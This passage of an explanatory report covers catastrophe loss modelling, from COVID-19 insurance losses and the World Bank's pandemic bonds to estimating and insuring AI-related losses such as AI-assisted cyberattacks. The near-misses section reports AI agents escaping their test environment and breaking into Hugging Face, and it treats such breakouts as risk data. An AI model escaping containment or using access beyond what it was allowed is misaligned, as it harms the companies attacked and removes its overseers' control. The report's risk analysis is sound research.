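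Some modellers had considered business interruption, but mostly as a result of staff shortages. Wildemann and Ayscue (2017) advised insurers to use a Metabiota index to judge how well countries could cope with absent employees in an outbreak with a return period of 20 to 50 years. But in 2020 many businesses closed although their employees were healthy. Another Metabiota index came closer to anticipating this. Devex's *How might probability inform policy on pandemics?* calls it a "catalog of dread" because it accounted for the economic effects of public fear. After the pandemic, material from the Society of Actuaries (2022) listed government measures among the main influences on the course of a pandemic, and noted that earlier risk assessments had relied mostly on a few historical examples, above all the 1918 flu.

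Intelligent Insurer's *How COVID-19 insured losses map across to company exposures* gives the bank UBS's early estimates for the insurance lines with the largest losses.

| Type of insurance | UBS estimate |
|---|---|
| Business interruption | $7–22bn |
| Trade credit (customers who fail to pay) | $8–16bn |
| Event cancellation | $5–7bn |
| Workers' compensation | $4–6bn |
| Travel | $2–3bn |
| Total of these | $26–54bn |

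The total insured loss from COVID-19 emerged slowly. By August 2020, Artemis could trace only $21.5 billion in companies' own reports, while forecasts ranged from $30 billion to over $100 billion. Aon later gave a best estimate of $40 billion to $60 billion in *COVID-19 losses per geography and risk class*, and expected lawsuits to delay the final figure by perhaps five years. Leader's Edge (2025) cites industry commentary that puts the American property and casualty share alone at about $44 billion, and reports that losses across all types of insurance could exceed $200 billion. These figures are loosely sourced. A firmer figure is available for the Lloyd's market, which paid about £6 billion in COVID-19 claims in 2020, roughly a third of it for cancelled events, according to Lloyd's own *Human pandemic*.

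Business interruption had the widest range because insurers and customers disagreed about what the policies covered. A standard policy pays for lost income when physical damage, such as a fire, closes the business, but a virus leaves no obvious damage. Many policies also explicitly excluded disease because insurers thought the risk was too large and unpredictable to quantify, according to an article quoted on the blog Isegoria. Their concern was reasonable, since a pandemic can close restaurants in every country at once.

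Other policies had extensions, often ambiguously worded, for disease or for closure by public authorities. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in a test case, while most American courts sided with insurers. Reinsurers faced the same problem through the insurers they covered. An executive of the reinsurer TransRe told Insurance Journal in 2020 that the industry "certainly did not model or price for" business interruption in property catastrophe contracts.

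AIR's model added up life insurance losses in several countries at once. But a company that sold several kinds of insurance could lose money on all of them in 2020 while its investments also fell in value. AIR had mentioned this possibility in its advice to users but did not include it in its loss figures.

### How the World Bank's bonds worked

The best-known test of a pandemic model was the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. The Bank designed it to pay the world's poorest countries quickly in an outbreak, after donors were slow to respond to the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa in 2014 and 2015. A Bank official claimed that the facility, had it existed, could have raised $100 million by July 2014, three months before money began to arrive on that scale, according to a Reuters report in the Sunday Times (Sri Lanka).

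The facility combined a pool of donors' cash, which a committee could spend at its discretion, with insurance, for which donors paid the premiums. In June 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose principal if an outbreak met set conditions. It also arranged $105 million of swaps, contracts that would pay under similar conditions. The table takes the terms from World Bank (2017), the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, and the modelled probabilities from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

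| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Diseases | new pandemic flu, coronaviruses | coronaviruses, filoviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bond coupon above Libor | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Premium for the risk | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Modelled chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Deaths needed for a coronavirus payout | 2,500 | 250 |
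| Share lost in a coronavirus outbreak | 16.67% | 100% |

Libor was a standard interest rate for loans between banks. The coupon is 0.4 points below the risk premium in both classes, probably because the Bank paid slightly less than Libor for the use of investors' money.

If the probabilities AIR calculated are yearly, as is usual for catastrophe bonds, Class B had about a 26% chance of some loss over three years and Class A about 14%. Expected payouts on the bonds and swaps together were $21.4 million a year. If the swaps cost the same as the bonds, premiums were $36.2 million a year, so donors could expect to get back 59 cents of every dollar of premium. This was cheap for a catastrophe bond, with premiums at 1.9 times expected losses for Class A and 1.5 times for Class B. Strong demand had pushed premiums down during the sale, from at least 12.25% to 11.5% for Class B.

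### The conditions for a payout

The 386-page prospectus set separate conditions for different diseases. A flu pandemic needed at least 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days, and Ebola needed at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, according to Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*. For a coronavirus, all of the following had to be true:

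- at least 250 cases in a rolling count, and deaths above the threshold for the class, in countries that can borrow from the World Bank;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the borrowing countries.

Middle-income countries such as China counted towards the conditions, but only the poorest could receive the money. AIR checked the conditions against WHO reports.

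### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2018, and a second, much larger outbreak followed that summer. Artemis reports that by December confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30% payout on Class B. In June 2019 the disease crossed into Uganda. By then deaths had reached almost 1,400, enough for a 60% payout. That would have been $57 million from the bonds and, if the swaps had the same terms, another $33 million from the swaps.

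The bonds and swaps paid nothing, although almost 2,300 people eventually died in Congo. Only a handful died in Uganda, far fewer than the 20 that the contract required, and the outbreak also had to meet a growth condition. The committee in charge of the cash spent $61.4 million on the two outbreaks, so in this case its discretion released money when the automatic trigger did not.

### COVID-19

The next outbreak eventually met every condition, but slowly.

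| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Start of the outbreak under the contract |
| 25 February 2020 | WHO counts 2,700 deaths, most in China, enough for both classes |
| 27 February | Iran reports 26 deaths, enough for a second country |
| 11 March | WHO declares a pandemic |
| 24 March | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| 9 April | AIR finds that cases are not growing exponentially |
| 16 April | AIR finds that the growth condition was met from 31 March |
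| 27 April | The facility divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |

The growth test failed the first time partly because of China. DBRS Morningstar's *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* points out that China's case numbers had stabilised after mid-February but still counted in the 12-week calculation. If weekly cases fall from 10,000 to 1,000 in one country while doubling three times elsewhere, from 500 to 4,000, the combined number falls from 10,500 to 5,000, even though the disease is spreading rapidly almost everywhere. The contract's formula was more complicated but had the same weakness.

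The failed test attracted most of the attention because worldwide deaths had passed 100,000 by then, but it delayed the payout by only a week. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?* had calculated that AIR could report on 9 April at the earliest, since the growth calculation could start only after the 12-week wait. WHO had counted 292,142 cases in 187 countries and territories by 22 March, two days before that wait ended. Investors judged the outcome sooner, and by 2 March some were offering as little as 5 cents on the dollar for Class B bonds.

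Class B lost all of its $150 million. Class A lost 16.67% of its $275 million, or about $45.8 million. The 64 countries received about $3 million each on average, and none received more than $15 million. The facility had transferred all the money by the end of September.

### What investors and countries received

Bond investors earned $96 million in interest before the write-down, according to Alloway, and lost $132.5 million of principal. Roughly three-quarters of the interest compensated them for taking pandemic risk, and the rest was ordinary interest. Class A investors still made a small profit, because they earned about $41 million from nearly three years of the coupon above Libor and lost $37.5 million in the write-down. Class B investors and the reinsurers behind the swaps bore almost all of the other losses.

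Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the bonds and swaps, and countries received $195.84 million. The World Bank cites these figures in its defence, but they depend on a pandemic having happened within the three years. Without one, donors would have paid about the same premiums and countries would have received nothing. The expected payout of 59 cents per dollar of premium is a fairer measure, and an insurance buyer may accept that return in exchange for having money in an emergency.

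Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the Bank for more than 30 years, argued that the Bank did not need to pay that price. Its fund for the poorest countries already had billions of dollars for emergencies, and governments can usually borrow more cheaply than they can buy insurance. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, compared the scheme to "insuring my toaster". The Bank planned to spend $160 billion on COVID-19 over 15 months, more than 800 times the payout.

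Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president when it sold the bonds, replied that public money had been unreliable in emergencies and that the facility had raised as much as it could. His criticism of public money was fair for 2014. But a contract that pays automatically is better than waiting for donors only if it pays early, and this one could not pay for a coronavirus in the first 12 weeks. The Bank also notes that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the insurance was triggered. That count is for 31 March, more than two weeks before AIR announced the result and about a month before money could reach any country. The count would also have missed infections in countries that tested few people.

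### Faults in the model and faults in the contract

AIR's model included both Ebola and coronaviruses, and it estimated about a one-in-four chance of a Class B loss within three years. One payout in that time is unsurprising, so these events are not evidence that AIR had the wrong disease frequencies. The payout would also have been consistent with a probability twice or half as large.

The contract caused both the missed Ebola payout and most of the COVID-19 delay. Jonas argued that the Bank had set late, complicated conditions to make a payout less likely and so attract investors. The alternative was to pay investors more. For example, looser conditions might have raised Class B's expected loss from 7.74% to 10% a year. If the premium had stayed at about 1.5 times the expected loss, it would have risen from 11.5% to about 14.9%. That would have cost donors another $5 million a year on $150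 million of cover, and they could have decided whether quicker help was worth the extra money.

The pandemic bonds relied on cases that governments found and reported, whereas parametric hurricane bonds use wind speeds recorded by instruments. AIR had written in 2016 that reported numbers were likely to understate real outbreaks, because some countries have fewer doctors and tests. The bonds also required laboratories to confirm more than 20% of cases, so a country short of tests could have a severe outbreak and still fail the condition.

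A more accurate death rate would not have helped the insurers that lost money on cancelled events and closed restaurants, because their models omitted those claims.

### Pandemic cover after the bonds

The World Bank dropped its plans for a second set of bonds, let the insurance lapse in July 2020, and closed the facility in April 2021. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* called the decision a pity and argued for fixing the triggers. Since 2022 the Bank has hosted the Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants to prepare for outbreaks, whereas the old facility could pay only once an outbreak had begun.

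A new bond would probably have to pay investors more. Investors buy catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes seldom affect their other investments, but COVID-19 caused losses on the bonds and in the stock market at the same time. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which bought some of the bonds, told Alloway that his firm would probably have bought a new series that excluded COVID-19.

Specialised cover has been available to businesses since before the pandemic. Doyle (2020), testifying to Congress for the broker Marsh & McLennan, described PathogenRX, a 2018 policy for industries such as aviation, hotels and retail. According to Marsh's *PathogenRX Fact Sheet*, Munich Re underwrites it and Metabiota supplied the modelling. But after 2020 many property insurers and reinsurers added broader exclusions for infectious disease. Congresswoman Maxine Waters proposed that the American government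 pay up to $750 billion a year of insurers' pandemic claims, modelled on its terrorism insurance programme, but Congress did not pass her bill.

The models are still most useful to life and health insurers. Verisk's later version of AIR's model covers deaths in the same seven countries as the 2016 example. RMS's *Drivers of Pandemic Risk* announced work on business interruption, a risk it called "unmodellable" (the quotation marks are in the original). To price that cover, RMS would have to estimate how a virus spreads, which governments will close which businesses, and for how long.

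## Building a loss model for AI risks

People who model AI losses have even less history to learn from than pandemic modellers had, but they can still try each step of the catastrophe-model procedure and see where it fails. The research organisation SaferAI has made the fullest attempt, in two papers from December 2025 about criminals and governments that use AI to attack computer systems.

### Hurricanes and AI, step by step

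| Step | Hurricane model | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Event set | tens of thousands of simulated storms, each with a yearly rate | lists of scenarios, mostly without rates |
| Hazard record | storm tracks since the 1850s | a few years of incidents, plus test scores for AI models that developers soon replace |
| Exposure | addresses, building types and insured values | which companies use which AI systems, for what, and with what permissions |
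| Vulnerability function | share of a building's value that a given wind destroys | harm that follows from a given AI capability or failure |
| Insurance terms | deductibles and limits in the contract | the same, but many policies don't mention AI |

Hurricane modellers lacked loss data, but they had a century of storm records and knew the physics that links a storm's pressure to its winds and its winds to the force on a wall. Old storms remain useful evidence because the atmosphere still works the same way. Modellers of AI risks have no long record of the hazard, and the hazard itself keeps changing.

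The two rates in the long dispute over hurricane landfalls differ by only 36%. AI capabilities have changed far more than that in much less time. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles for testing AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 puzzles Anthropic gave it. An attack rate from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to 2026, even if someone had measured it perfectly.

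Cybercrime also changes quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. The LockBit group rented out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its customers collected roughly $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and mid-2023. Police disrupted the group in early 2024, and average payouts were about $30,000 that year and $5,000 in 2025.

Exposure is hard to observe too. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report for the cyber modelling firm CyberCube, explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. Suppose a scan shows that 600 of an insurer's policyholders use the same AI model, and a long outage would cost the insurer $1 million for each one that can't work without it. With the same scan results, the insurer would lose $30 million if 5%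 of them depend on the model that heavily, or $240 million if 40% do.

An insurer can borrow an existing vulnerability function for some harms. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car suffers much the same injuries as one hit by a human driver, so ordinary motor claims are a reasonable guide to the cost. The insurer has no existing function to borrow for the damage a criminal could do with a new AI model.

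Even the last step, which is mostly arithmetic for hurricanes, is uncertain for AI. Cyber policies distinguish malicious acts from accidents, and Laux and colleagues point out that a computer break-in by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can be neither.

### CyberCube's event families

On 1 September, CyberCube (2026) published six "event families" for AI, the closest thing insurers have to an outline of an event set. For each family, the table gives one case that Laux and colleagues list.

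| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer builds or trains the AI breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives bad information to a person who acts on it | Deloitte's partial refund on an A$440,000 report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | Air Canada's liability for a refund its chatbot had made up |
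| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | $243m award against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI, or trick it | $25.6m that the engineering firm Arup lost after a deepfake video call |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI model or its suppliers fail or become unavailable | Withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, under pressure from the US government |

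The families have no rates or loss estimates, so nobody could compute an average annual loss from them, but they are useful for checking what a loss model omits. Insurance Times (2026) reported in April that insurers were treating AI as a multiplier of existing cyber risk. A multiplier on cyber attack rates can represent the fifth family, but not a copyright settlement or a car crash.

Most of the examples affected one company at a time. An insurer can pool such losses as it pools house fires, provided they are independent. The sixth family is closest to a hurricane, since one failure could interrupt every company that relies on the same AI model. CyberCube has asked catastrophe modellers to represent these shared dependencies explicitly, from computing power and cloud services to the providers of AI models. Bad output could also cause losses at many companies at once. If thousands of firms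 use one AI model to check contracts and it misreads a clause, their clients' claims will all arrive together.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI deals mainly with the fifth family. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general procedure in six steps, and the cyber paper applies it to nine kinds of attack. These range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. For each kind, the expected yearly damage is

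number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimate a baseline without useful help from AI, using police and industry reports and case studies. In their ransomware scenario, gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized firms. To estimate the number of gangs, they start with about 700 customers of the main ransomware providers. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of the 200 attack firms of the right size, and that 40% of those both lock and steal the victim's files. About 29% of the remaining gangs get in by exploiting a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

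An attempt must complete a series of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. The baseline chance is 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining wider privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for locking the files. Each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them gives about an 11% chance of completing all five. Victims then pay about 30% of the time, so roughly 3% of attempts earn a ransom. The full model has a few more steps that nearly always succeed.

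To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers link each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts look at a particular task and estimate the factor, assuming that attackers have an AI model that can solve that task and all easier ones.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine agreed to take part. They gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence in that range, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person. SaferAI therefore used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

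The factors go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. A computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to obtain a distribution of yearly damage.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

An invented example shows how small changes multiply. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success causes $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI multiplies the attempts by 1.5, the success rate by 2 and the damage per success by 1.2, there are 150 attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success causes $60 million of damage, so the expected damage rises to $360 million a year.

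Suppose each of these final factors could be three times too high or too low, so that the 90% interval for attempts, for example, runs from 50 to 450. If the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, some will cancel, and the total will be uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 either way instead of 27. Its 90% interval runs from about $54 million to $2.4 billion.

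The mean of this distribution is about $700 million, nearly twice the central estimate, because doubling the estimate adds more dollars than halving it removes. An insurer that multiplied the three best guesses would charge about half the expected loss.

The errors may not be independent, because an expert who thinks AI is very powerful will probably give high values for all three factors. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from $13 million to $9.7 billion and the mean would be about $2.7 billion. SaferAI accounts for some of this correlation by taking all the factors in each simulation from the same expert.

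The $2.4 billion figure means there is a 5% chance that the long-run average loss is higher, not that it is a 1-in-20-year loss. If the three factors were exactly right, about six attacks would succeed each year, and chance alone would push the yearly total above $600 million in about one year in 23. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore much larger than aleatory uncertainty in this example.

An insurer would also want to know whether the attacks are separate. A single attack that spread through shared software and cost $36 billion once every hundred years would average the same $360 million a year, but the insurer would need far more capital to cover it. SaferAI's results describe uncertainty about average yearly harm, so they don't provide an exceedance curve. Murray and colleagues recognise that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling.

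### What the experts and the simulated experts estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with 2025 AI than without it. The largest relative increase was in amateur fraud by email, because AI already writes convincing personalised messages. Expected damage was significantly higher again with an AI model able to solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

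Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that 2025's AI tools would slow or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably comes from their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented example, shrinking the uncertainty on each factor from threefold to 1.5-fold would cut the mean from about $700 million to $394 million, with no change in what AI can do.

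SaferAI could compare the estimates of human and simulated experts in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

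The human estimates also had problems. A few very high ones pulled the mean above the 75th percentile of the distribution. One expert's figure for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task. The researchers weighted all nine experts equally, though Cooke's calibration questions might have shown whose ranges deserved more trust.

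*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller pilot, run in March 2025, that found where experts disagree. It covered only one step, whether a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware against a large company. The chance of success without AI was 25%. Experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks. Seven people answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question.

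The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same puzzles. For the fourth of the five tasks, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, one group's final estimates were 55% to 60% and the other's were 33%. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI model that could solve such a puzzle would help them a great deal. The second replied that real malware has to work in a messy environment, unlike the tidy and isolated one of a puzzle.

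That disagreement matters more than any refinement of the statistics. The second group's 33% is 1.3 times the baseline, and the first group's 60% is 2.4 times. Using these ratios as the success multiplier in the invented example gives $234 million and $432 million. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't settle the question. They recommend uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI.

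### Benchmarks that AI models have overtaken

A capability score is a worse measure of a hazard than wind speed, because an AI model that solves a hard task may still fail an easy one, whereas a 140 mph wind will break anything that a 120 mph wind would. SaferAI ranked 47 flaws in BountyBench from easiest to hardest, and an OpenAI coding agent found the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to find only the 14 easiest flaws. The rule is reasonable, but it discards the agent's success on the flaw ranked 41st.

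The scores also go out of date quickly. At the time of the pilot, most AI models could solve unaided only puzzles that the fastest human team had finished within about 11 minutes. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving half of the puzzles that had taken the fastest team 21 to 90 minutes, so newer models had already passed the pilot's "current" level on Cybench. The December paper's BountyBench score was already out of date when the paper appeared, because the public leaderboard didn't include newer models. SaferAI acknowledged that this probably made its estimates of current uplift too low.

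Newer AI models such as Claude Mythos are more capable, so SaferAI's "state of the art" results describe an earlier generation. Its results for an AI model that has mastered both benchmarks are probably the better guide to 2026, but the human experts were least certain about those. The two benchmarks can't distinguish between AI models beyond that level, so SaferAI would need harder tests and new estimates.

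### Estimating the risk of bioterrorism

Righetti and Halstead, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, have used conditional estimates for a much rarer event, an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. According to Murray and colleagues, they estimate how much more likely such an epidemic would become under a stated assumption, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

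The advantage of this approach is that researchers can test the condition, at least in part, by giving AI to one group of students and not to another. Finding out how many people would want to use the skill is much harder, and no test of the AI model can narrow the range of estimates. Suppose AI made a million more people capable. There would be one attempt per century if one in 100 million of them tried each year, but one a year if one in a million did.

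If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened in 30 years, its yearly rate was probably below 10%, since at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of so long a gap. But that limit applies to years when attackers didn't have capable AI, and an insurer needs the rate for next year.

### Near misses as frequency data

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents involving several of its own models. For someone estimating the frequency of much larger losses, these intrusions are near misses, like the foiled terrorist plots that RMS counted.

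Suppose researchers learn of four such intrusions in six months. That is a rate of eight a year, but with four events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 a year. They also need to estimate the share of intrusions that would cause a large insured loss. If that share is between 1% and 20%, the rate of large losses could be anywhere from one every 45 years to four a year. Better counting would narrow the range for how often intrusions happen, but not the range for the share that cause large losses.

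It's also unclear which events to count. One public database records "hazards" as well as incidents that caused harm. Its entry on Claude Mythos, the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026), is based on news coverage of a plausible danger. According to its machine-written summary of 1 July, no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred. A modeller who counted such entries would largely be measuring how much journalists write about AI. Incidents that companies disclose are better evidence, though companies can disclose only what they detect, and victims often don't report incidents because they want to protect their reputations.

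Developers can repeat near misses in AI, unlike those in terrorism. A developer can put the same AI model in a copy of the same test environment a thousand times. If it breaks out 12 times, the estimated chance per run is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. Researchers have similarly simulated thousands of alternative tracks for one hurricane. In both cases, the result depends on the starting point. The 1.2% applies only to one AI model, one task and one set of safeguards. Applying it to ten million customer tasks a year would predict 120,000 breakouts, which would be far too many if most of those tasks gave the agent no reason or opportunity to break out. A modeller would need test environments that resemble ordinary use, and would have to repeat the tests for each new AI model.

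Near misses are more useful for writing scenarios and estimating the likelihood of individual steps in a chain of events than for estimating the overall frequency of losses.

### Useful estimates or false precision

SaferAI argues for publishing numbers mainly because they let people see exactly where they disagree. In its ransomware baseline, for example, the assumption that 40% of gangs both lock and steal files comes from one survey, while others found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases (some of which may have involved theft alone). A critic who prefers 90% can change that figure and see the estimated number of gangs rise from about 9 to 21, which would be impossible if SaferAI had only called the risk "significant".

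Numerical estimates can also be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when yearly figures for actual damage show no change. For common crimes, this test could work within a few years, much sooner than for a 1-in-100-year hurricane. But it would need better data than anyone has now, because attackers rarely report their failures and estimates of the damage vary widely. The results would also be hard to interpret because SaferAI leaves out defenders' response to AI, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools first. If damage didn't rise, either the estimates were too high or the defenders had caught up.

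One objection is that multiplying ten guesses produces another guess that only looks like a measurement. SaferAI concedes much of this, calling its results illustrative and advising against using the exact figures for decisions. It also assumes that attackers can get round every safeguard on an AI model, so its estimates would be too high wherever safeguards work.

Decomposition also misses events that nobody has thought of. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker. Seven months after the paper appeared, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. Estimating the nine scenarios more carefully would not have revealed this omission. SaferAI's general method is also meant to cover loss of control over AI, so a tenth scenario could now describe such an attack, just as modellers added storm surge after Katrina.

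The width of the range is a more immediate problem for pricing. The top of the range in the invented example is 45 times the bottom, whereas the three commercial cyber models differed by a factor of 2.3 on the worldwide 200-year loss. An underwriter can't set a defensible premium from a 45-fold range, although a company could use the calculation to decide which step of an attack to defend first. If researchers measured one of the three factors exactly, the range would narrow to about 22-fold, from $76 million to $1.7 billion. They would have to measure that factor again whenever attackers obtained a more capable AI model.

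## Insuring AI risks without a claims record

Estimates of AI harm are still too uncertain to support a premium, yet insurers already sell cover for some AI losses. They can do so because they cap payouts at low amounts. Armilla, which writes AI liability policies on behalf of insurers, offers limits of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Other insurers have added clauses that exclude AI, and many older policies don't mention it.

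### Covered, silent and excluded

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents. In 969, the threat had nothing to do with the product or the documents were too vague. Of the other 461, insurers claimed to cover 52.7%, excluded 19.7% and left 27.5% unclear. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they treat 52.7% as an upper limit.

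| Loss | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| False output from an AI system | Several AI policies name it; under professional liability policies the answer depends on the wording |
| Falling accuracy as conditions change ("model drift") | Munich Re has covered it since 2018, by backing guarantees that companies give their customers |
| Deepfake fraud | The cyber insurer Coalition pays for the response; the customer's crime policy may or may not pay for the stolen money |
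| Employees' unapproved use of AI tools | No insurer expressly covers it, and several exclude it |
| False claims to investors about a company's AI | No insurer expressly covers it, and directors' liability policies usually exclude deliberate falsehoods |
| Failure of an AI model that many companies use | An insurer might pay one policyholder's claim, but no product covers the combined losses of many insurers |

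Cases where it is unclear whether a policy covers AI losses resemble "silent cyber", the industry's name for cyber losses under policies that didn't mention them. The NotPetya malware exposed that problem in 2017, and Lloyd's then required its underwriters to state in property policies, by 2020, whether cyber losses were covered.

Verisk, which also drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. Any insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt them. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability. By Leung and colleagues' count, Berkley's exclusion removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats, while Verisk's exclusions remove cover for three. The count of three depends on their cautious reading of the phrase "arising out of", which a court could read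 much more widely. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial have also filed exclusions, but the filings don't show how many policies contain them.

A companion paper matches the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, which caused none of the incidents, and only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent cause. Insurers may have chosen the wrong risks, but public incidents can't show whether they did, because news outlets seldom report a slow decline in accuracy such as model drift. Claims data could show this, but no insurer has published a claims history for an AI policy.

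### One AI model, many claims

Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few AI models as the only really new insurance problem among the threats they studied. Most companies build on AI models from a handful of developers. One faulty update, security flaw or government order could therefore produce claims from many policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 400 AI policies, each with a $5 million limit, and each policyholder has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect four a year, or $20 million. Now suppose that 240 of the policyholders use the same AI model, and that a tenth of their risk comes from a fault that would hit all of them together. The average is still $20 million a year, but about once in 1,000 years the insurer would owe $1.2 billion for that fault alone, equal to 60 years of average claims.

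The insurer could cap its total payment for any one developer's failure. With a cap of $100 million, each of the 240 policyholders would receive about $417,000 instead of $5 million. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce such caps, or to exclude developers' failures, before anyone sets up a larger scheme. Customers can also keep a second AI model ready to take over if the first fails. Developers already promise to defend customers against some copyright claims, but they won't accept unlimited responsibility for whatever customers do with the developers' models.

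AI losses are arguably new to insurers because a model can keep running while it gives wrong answers. Customers may not notice for months, and their claims may then fall under professional, employment and product liability policies as well as cyber ones. An insurer that adds up only its cyber policies would miss most of the accumulation. Leung and colleagues point out that no outside event like a named storm starts these losses and that nobody has a scale like wind speed for their severity. This partly overstates the novelty, because both were also true of the CrowdStrike outage.

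### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers pass their largest losses to investors by sponsoring catastrophe bonds, each triggered by a defined AI disaster. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would rate developers' safety practices, and developers with worse ratings would pay more. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in such an index.

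They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, since investors charge more for risks that nobody can model well. They add the expected loss to its multiple, 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, to get a yearly payment of 10% to 14%. But the market usually defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, so the spread should be 8% to 12%. The table shows how much cover five developers could buy if each paid $10 million a year.

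| Calculation | Spread | Cover for $50m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil's | 10–14% | $357m–500m |
| Usual definition | 8–12% | $417m–625m |

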